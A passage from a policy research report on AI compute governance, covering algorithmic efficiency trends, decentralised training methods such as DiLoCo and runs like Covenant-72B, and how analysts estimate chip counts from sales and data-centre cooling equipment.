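| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6× (1–50×) |
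| Scher | Catching up, with distilled models, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted); own judgement 20× (2–200×) |
| Epoch AI essay | The author's best guess for all training | 10× (2–50×) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) |

For matching an existing capability, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed now looks too low as a central estimate, because it leaves out post-training and distillation. A factor of about 10 to 20 seems more likely, though a factor of 4 would not be surprising.

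### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 paper implied that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a statistical estimate cannot show which inventions produced the improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern model at a time with an older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. They tested a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. In the paper's original version, a newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, a newer activation function (a small step inside each layer) by 17%, and a change in how the model rescales its internal signals by 87%. Different schedules for adjusting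 the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of a modern model at once to build something close to a Transformer of 2017. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as this older one, whereas multiplying the savings measured separately, as the usual theory does, predicted 3.43 times. The researchers suggest that an older part may work worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one part at a time therefore overstates what each invention contributed.

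In the paper's latest version, from November 2026, the improvements tested give a total gain of 7.9 times for models trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Adding published estimates for three untested improvements (better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models made of specialised parts) raises the total to about 76 times. The 2024 estimate is still 290 times as large.

Their scaling experiments explain most of the gap. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. In each family, the error in predicting text fell towards a floor of 1.9 according to a power law:

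error − 1.9 = A × (training compute)^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. An experiment at one small size would therefore miss nearly all of the advantage at large scale.

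Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the 2023 frontier based on a trend across notable models, though the largest models that year used far more. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and quantity of data, which developers adopted after 2022, cut it by another 3.7, and the remaining inventions by 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year. This total is about half the 6,930 in the earlier version. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The remaining gap with the 2024 estimate, a factor of 6.5, might come from better data, many small inventions, or error in the extrapolation.

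The error could be large. No experiment used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those on LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷, so the LSTM curve has to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves pinned to the measured results, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have done better at scale. The experiments also exclude anything invented after 2023, such as reasoning training.

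The finding that most gains depend on scale is more robust than the estimate of the total gain, because it held in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. They may have understated how much the gains depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers on models made of specialised parts. Gundlach and colleagues had credited that design with a constant twofold saving. One paper found a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the saving grew with scale.

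There is therefore no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers with the same design. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because each model is bigger than the last, but doesn't rise at all when measured against simpler Transformers. The 63% comes from growth in compute, so a forecaster would be wrong to take it as the pace at which developers invent better algorithms.

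Developers with large budgets have therefore gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would have given over ten years. Governments worried about small sites can take little reassurance from this, because a single modern AI chip can perform 10¹⁶ operations in under half a minute.

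### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of what cheaper training does. A developer's money buys operations at a rate that depends on chip prices, and the operations produce performance at a rate that depends on algorithms:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. For example, according to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

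When training gets cheaper, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). If a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each keep their budgets constant as efficiency improves, the company reaches a new ability first, then the firm, and eventually the individual, by which time the company has moved well beyond it.

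The leaders' actual advantage is greater than this, because they increase their budgets faster than anyone else and keep many of their methods secret. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some inventions save more compute at larger training scales, which widens the gap further.

The performance effect supports Sastry and colleagues' argument for watching the biggest developers and using their lead to build defences. For instance, a leading developer could use its model to find and fix software flaws before attackers with older models exploit them.

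The access effect matters when a capability is dangerous even if others have better models. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a better model in another company's data centre may not be able to undo the harm. Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings, points beyond which a better model is no more useful for a task. Once leaders reach a ceiling, everyone else catches up. In either case, the faster efficiency improves, the less time a government has to prepare.

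Capabilities often spread sooner than any efficiency estimate suggests, because some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

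The lag in hacking ability seems to be a little longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at 6 to 7 months for the next version, GLM-5.3. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

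These lags are between well-funded developers, so they don't show how soon a small site could train such a model. But a small site doesn't need to train a model it can download. For abilities that open-weight developers release, the warning period is months, whether efficiency improves 3-fold or 20-fold a year. The dispute over the rate matters most for abilities that every leading developer keeps closed.

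### What one small unit could train

Consider a unit of 576 chips, small enough to be a single modular data centre. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, and that the operator achieves 40% utilisation. In 90 days the unit delivers:

576 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An ability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP is out of reach by a factor of 5.6. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, the wait in years is ln(5.6) / ln(r), which is about 1.6 years at 3 times a year and 0.6 years at 20 times. The same calculation works for other rates and for an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP:

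| Annual fall in compute needed | Wait for a 10²⁵ FLOP ability | Wait for a 10²⁶ FLOP ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 2.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 3× | 1.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 6× | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |
| 10× | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 20× | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |

For the lower level, then, the tenfold disagreement over the rate changes the wait by less than two years. An operator could shorten the wait further by running the same unit for a whole year, which would deliver 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the capability would then come within reach in under four months. Newer chips would also shorten the wait. On its own, the unit would fall below the limit of about 760 H100s in the US rule on remote access.

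Scale dependence lengthens the wait only a little. The table assumes that a new method cuts compute by the same share at 10²⁴ FLOP as at 10²⁵, and Ho and colleagues warn that this may be false. If a future invention's advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did, it would reduce compute by about half as large a factor for the unit's operator as for someone training at 10²⁵ FLOP. The unit is also sizeable by the standards of the scaling experiments, since it would pass 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 frontier in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, in about 16 hours.

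The larger uncertainty is whether the operator would have the methods. The fast rates of decline in Scher's data depend partly on distillation, which requires access to a stronger model, and partly on techniques that leading developers no longer publish. An operator with neither would have to wait for others to rediscover or leak them.

### A chip count that understates what the chips can do

Efficiency also affects how much work an H100-equivalent, the unit people use to count chips, can do. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than capacity in 8-bit operations, so the average H100-equivalent could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

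Two owners with the same number of H100-equivalents may have quite different capacities. One with older chips might be able to run far fewer agents than one with new chips that have faster memory and better links. A government that limited each owner to a fixed number of H100-equivalents would in effect raise the limit every year for anyone who replaced old chips with new ones. A fairly simple remedy is to record how many chips of each model an owner has and convert to a suitable unit later, because an inventory that keeps only the converted total can't be corrected.

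Better software also lets owners do more with the chips they already have. The estimate that Tadepalli relies on most implies that the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls by about 3.2 times a year, excluding gains from better hardware. At that rate, an owner with the same chips could answer about three times as many such questions a year later. Chip counts are therefore better for comparing owners at one date than for tracking one owner's abilities over time.

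### Whether scarce compute slows the search for efficiency

If most efficiency gains depend on scale, then limiting compute should slow those gains too. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers who cannot train large models miss the larger gains, and may never find the inventions that produce them, because such inventions can look unimpressive in small experiments. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so a laboratory needs a lot of compute to find out which ones work.

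Forethought estimated from the paper's earlier figures that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months as compute actually grew. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from one invention, the Transformer.

One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability would otherwise keep falling by a factor of 3 each year. If much of that fall depends on ever larger training runs, the cap alone would slow it, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Forethought argues that it would be hard to hold algorithms back while letting training runs grow. At today's scale even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so it would be hard to keep researchers with enough compute from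 noticing it.

The argument is weaker for improvements in data. Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, but a follower can get much of the benefit cheaply by training on a stronger model's outputs. Some data techniques may even favour small developers. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small scale but hurt when enough compute was used. A cap on training runs would therefore probably slow the discovery of new designs but do much less to stop people from matching existing abilities.

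### Data that would settle the rate

Better measurements of the efficiency rate would be very useful. Tadepalli used a simulation to test whether AI systems could speed up AI research indefinitely without more chips. Uncertainty about the efficiency rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, and the other five inputs together accounted for 24%.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs of a type several generations old. A university with a modest cluster could afford to repeat them at 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP, which would show whether the curves stay straight. Accounting for data quality and reasoning training would take more effort, since no public study has measured either across a wide range of scales.

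The leading developers probably already have the most informative results, because they need to know how each new training recipe performs at several scales before they commit to a large run. If just one of them gave a regulator the curves of performance against compute for two successive recipes on the same tests, the regulator could read off how much compute the newer recipe saves at 10²⁴ FLOP and at 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would also have to state the compute used in post-training and in any teacher model, which outsiders can now only guess.

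In September 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used, after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some developer would have reached a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The main critic of the method predicted 3 × 10²³, which is still a 13-fold fall in a year. If the compute needed fell only 3-fold a year, it would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that date. The deadline has now passed, so anyone with a reliable compute figure for the model that reached 65 with the least training compute, and its score on the same version of the index, could check these three figures.

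## Whether a large training run can be spread over many small sites

The 576-chip unit in the example above worked alone. If operators could combine many such units into one training run, a rule applied to one facility at a time would miss the run. Groups have already trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on machines that communicated over the public internet, though with only about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run.

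### Why training has needed chips close together

Training proceeds in steps. In the simplest way of sharing the work, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. The groups average their gradients, apply the same corrections to every copy and start on the next batch.

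A model too large for one chip has to be divided among several. Pipeline parallelism gives each device some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results from one device to the next. Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications between chips, which creates so much traffic that developers normally keep it inside a single server.

All of this depends on fast links. Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and chips in different servers tens of gigabytes, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers, and a signal's round trip takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds instead of a few microseconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train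 DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each of the roughly 235,000 updates would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

Each group of chips also has to wait for the slowest group to finish a step before starting the next. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time because it controlled all the hardware. A network whose computers joined and left every few minutes would spend most of its time restarting.

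### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Most attempts to train across distant sites build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. One round works as follows:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often hundreds, without contacting the others.
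3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the round began, and sends only that difference.
4. The sites' differences are averaged, and the average is used to update the shared model, which goes back to every site for the next round.

If θ is the shared model at the start of the round, θᵢ is site i's copy at the end of it, and k is the number of sites, the average is:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

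DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and uses momentum, which carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds. This worked better than simply adopting the average of all the copies. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be worse than a model whose copies had stayed in step throughout.

In the main experiment, the drift did little harm. Eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model, exchanging updates every 500 steps. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained with the same compute but synchronised at every step, with a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30 (lower is better). Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model Douillard and colleagues tried had 400 million parameters, which was tiny even in 2023.

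Sending updates less often reduces both traffic and the time chips sit idle. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 20 gigabytes, which a site with a 1 gigabit per second connection needs 160 seconds to send. Suppose each training step takes 23 seconds. If the site sends an update after every step, 100 steps involve 2,000 gigabytes of traffic and take about five hours, with the chips idle 87% of the time. If it sends only one update, at the end, the traffic is 20 gigabytes, the 100 steps take 41 minutes and the chips are idle for less than 7% of the time.

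Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the delay further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. Others compress the updates by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

None of this reduces the number of operations needed to train a model, and each site must still have enough memory to train a complete copy. The smallest sites can therefore help train a large model only if developers also split the model across sites.

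### Distributed and decentralised training

Large companies and volunteer projects both use these methods, for different reasons. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates all the sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the machines and no central organisation coordinates the work. Many writers, including Epoch AI, use "decentralised" for both.

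Large companies have already adopted distributed training because they cannot get enough power at any single site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Start-ups promote decentralised training as a way to build powerful models that no large company controls, and by mid-2025 they had raised about $145 million. Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to keep their lead because they have far more chips and can quickly adopt any technique the start-ups invent.

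### What developers have trained this way

INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, showed in 2024 that the method could work at a much larger scale than in the original experiments. Approved contributors on different continents supplied up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, and trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about eight minutes. The model was weak, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

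Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was much better. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They let anyone contribute computing power and used a blockchain to coordinate and reward the contributors. At least 70 took part, with an average of 17 contributing to each update. Each was expected to have at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip, so this was not a network of home computers.

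The contributors exchanged updates every 20 minutes. Each contributor sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved what it left out to add to its next update. This made the updates 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

They also say that no contributor's download speed exceeded 500 megabits per second, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. With those compression settings, each update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each chip instead of each contributor. If so, the run needed connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but not in homes.

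Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot show how much quality, if any, was lost by dispersing the training. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, likens Covenant-72B to the models that people were pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

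Google has made the most careful comparison with conventional training. Its Decoupled DiLoCo method, from April 2026, lets each group of chips keep training without waiting for the others. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back an updated version. A group that breaks down can rejoin later. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

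*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on eight groups of chips with no failures, averaged 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% for conventional training. When the researchers simulated the failures they would expect among 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system designed to cope with failures. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run.

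Covenant-72B's many owners and Google's mixed chips partly resolve two of the doubts Dean Ball raised in 2024, but his doubt about training on millions of home computers still looks justified.

The best evidence on training with home computers is Pluralis-8B, a model that Avraham and colleagues trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. They divided the model into seven stages, so each machine needed only enough memory for one stage, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model's error stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

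To compare these runs with the frontier, it helps to have their total compute. A common approximation for models of this kind is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
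|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,300 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,050 times as much |
| Google's 5-billion-parameter test (April 2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 17,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much |

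The real gap is probably wider, because leading developers rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A single 576-chip unit could deliver almost four times Covenant-72B's compute in 90 days, and as much as the whole Pluralis-8B run used in about 31 hours. For now, the owner of one modest data centre can train a larger model than any of these networks has trained.

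Reasoning training is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. A model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly out-of-date copy of the model. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though spreading out the training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

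### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether a company could conduct a 10-gigawatt training run without finding 10 gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and imagined a data centre beside each one, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Together, the data centres could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training run.

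The sites in this design synchronise after every step instead of using DiLoCo, which is possible because the steps are long and the company owns the cables. Processing one batch would take about five seconds. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so most of the synchronisation time would be spent transmitting the gradients. Sending them in under a quarter of a second would require each link to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during synchronisation, a 100-day run would take only five days longer.

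The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. A dispersed network has more points of failure, its builders need permits in several states, and a new training method might require the faster links that only a single campus can provide. But grid connection requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months, so Epoch AI expects runs above 10 gigawatts to use several sites, each with between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

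The industry has since moved in this direction. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a report from a supercomputing conference in November 2026, describes networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing to link AI chips across buildings, campuses and regions.

### Whether volunteers could reach the frontier

Epoch AI is more sceptical in its analysis of training over the public internet, mostly because it doubts that such projects can attract enough chips. Bandwidth seems a smaller obstacle, because developers have several ways to reduce traffic and have not yet combined them all.

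The compute used in the largest decentralised training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year, so a 1,000-fold gap between the two would close in about five years if both trends continued, though Epoch AI doubts they will. It looked at two large networks of independently owned computers to see how far decentralised training could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network consists of about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

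Comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Both comparisons are generous, since Folding@home's calculations were quite different from AI training and Bitcoin miners invested because the network paid them. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

More recent runs don't suggest that this is too pessimistic. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier. That is growth of about 5 times a year, no faster than at the frontier. This is only one pair of runs, and the next may be much larger. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was aiming for a model more than ten times the size. 0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier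 record with a model of 107 billion parameters, but parameter counts are a poor guide to compute.

Spreading a run over many sites may also waste compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight with DiLoCo lowered quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one. Google's results with eight groups of chips show almost no loss, so this estimate may already be too high. Nobody has tested the estimate with thousands of sites.

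### Which part of the count each arrangement makes harder

A company that links several very large sites does little to hide its chips. The smallest site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example would have almost twice the average power of the sites in Epoch's database, and grid operators and anyone with satellite images would notice all 23. It would be as easy as it is now to establish how many chips there are, where they are and who owns them. It would be harder to determine how they are used, because an official calculating a training run's total compute would need to know which sites took part and for how long. Current thresholds apply to a model's total compute wherever the training happens, so the developer must add up the compute used at each site, and outsiders can do little to check the total.

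Many medium-sized sites under one organisation's control are a bigger problem. It becomes harder to establish where the chips are, as well as what they are used for, because each building is less conspicuous and may be missing from public databases. The number of chips is less affected, because a large order appears in sales records wherever the chips end up. If the organisation rents from several providers, as in Ball's example, the owners may still be easy to identify. Kryś and colleagues call this splitting "compute structuring" and think that methods like DiLoCo have made it considerably more feasible, though they do not know how likely anyone is to attempt it. To detect it, providers would probably have to share information about their customers. Rahman (2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*) found in a simulation that clusters smaller than the proposed registration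 sizes could together exceed existing compute thresholds, though the cost rises steeply with scale.

A single owner spreading a large training run over many small sites is the case that most threatens a system based on inspecting facilities, and it has the least direct evidence. Google's tests had one owner but used only a few groups of chips. Covenant-72B had more participants, but they were independent and used little compute.

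When a training run uses volunteers' machines, it is harder to establish how many chips are involved, where they are and who owns them. Counts of AI chips generally leave out gaming cards, which did most of the computing for Pluralis-8B, and contributors can join and leave within a day. But the purpose of the computing is unusually easy to discover, because these projects advertise for contributors and publish their progress. A regulator could start by monitoring the projects' websites.

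If volunteers train a model together, there may be no developer to hold legally responsible. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network would have no obvious point at which a government could intervene or shut down a run. Existing projects are not fully decentralised, and the authorities would have had someone to contact about both Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. Contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through one company's cloud storage, and a validator chose which updates to accept. Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, operated the service that admitted new machines.

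### A test that would settle the matter

No one has yet fairly compared a large training run spread over many sites with a centralised one. Google compared its method with conventional training, but only on models of at most 9 billion parameters. Covenant-72B was larger, but had no centralised equivalent trained on the same data. Pluralis-8B had a centralised reference run and hundreds of participants, but used less compute than INTELLECT-1 had two years earlier.

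The most informative experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same data, once in a single data centre and once across about 100 small sites with ordinary internet connections, using at least 10²⁵ FLOP each time. If the efficiency lost to dispersal grows as Epoch AI's extrapolation assumes, the dispersed run would need about 2.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. A well-funded developer could afford that, so a result near 2.5 or below would mean that regulators could no longer rely on inspecting facilities one at a time. If the dispersed run needed 10 or more times as much compute, hardly anyone who could obtain the chips would choose to spread them out.

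Each run would take about 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so a large developer or a government would probably have to pay for the experiment. A cheaper version would train a model of about 10 billion parameters at 8, 32 and 128 sites, with the same data and total compute each time, and measure how quickly the loss grows with the number of sites.

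## How much compute sits in small and modular facilities, and who can see it

Spreading a training run over 100 small sites would require AI chips at those sites, and how much compute small sites hold is unknown. Outsiders have a fairly good estimate of the world's total compute and a fairly good map of the largest campuses. Some of the compute missing from that map is at small sites, but some is at large sites that researchers have not yet examined.

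### Estimating the total from sales

Estimates of total computing power start from chip designers' sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it between chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. This revenue was about $102 billion in the financial year ending January 2025. Most of it came from the H100 and H200 (the Hopper generation), which sold for roughly $25,000–32,000 each in 2024. The estimate for Google's TPUs starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and the cost of the parts. Huawei's figures are the least certain because they come directly from outside analysts.

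Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. It was about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, but the errors nearly cancelled, so its combined total was only about 2% too low.

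Sales figures show who was paid for a chip, and sometimes who bought it, but not which building it went to. Even national totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total in two ways. One writer added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad, and another worked back from the compute that Chinese models seemed to need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within a factor of ten.

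### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Finding out where the chips are means surveying sites one by one. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then buys satellite images and looks up permits. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. Researchers find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

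Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number of fans. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

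number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and other IT overheads)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of each chip relative to an H100

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that lights and power supplies also give off. The overheads in the second step cover the processors, memory and networking that surround each AI chip. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74.

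One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 megawatts, so the model's first step comes within 1% of the permit-based figure here.

The next steps need assumptions. The cooling overhead must be somewhere between 1 and 1.2 for a company like Google, and a value of 1.1 gives 191 megawatts of IT power. Suppose that the building contains only TPUv6e chips, which draw 380 watts each and have 0.93 times the speed of an H100:

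191,000,000 / (380 × 1.74) ≈ 289,000 chips ≈ 268,000 H100-equivalents

If the building were full of the older TPUv5e instead, the same towers would imply only about 97,000 H100-equivalents. The assumed chip therefore affects the estimate more than any likely error in measuring the fans. Epoch AI usually infers the chip from when the building opened and what its owner was buying at the time. Where a company has disclosed the type and number of chips, the calculation can be reversed to check the cooling estimate.

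According to the specifications, actual cooling capacity could be up to twice or as little as half of what the model predicts. In practice the model has done better. Where researchers had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For the Omaha example, that means a range of about 190,000 to 375,000 H100-equivalents before allowing for any doubt about the chips. (The model's developers tuned it to some of the same reference data, so the comparisons flatter it a little.)

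Mistakes can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was plainly too much. Using several sources reduces the risk. At the Stargate site in Abilene, estimates of each building's total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

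### How well the method works at other sites

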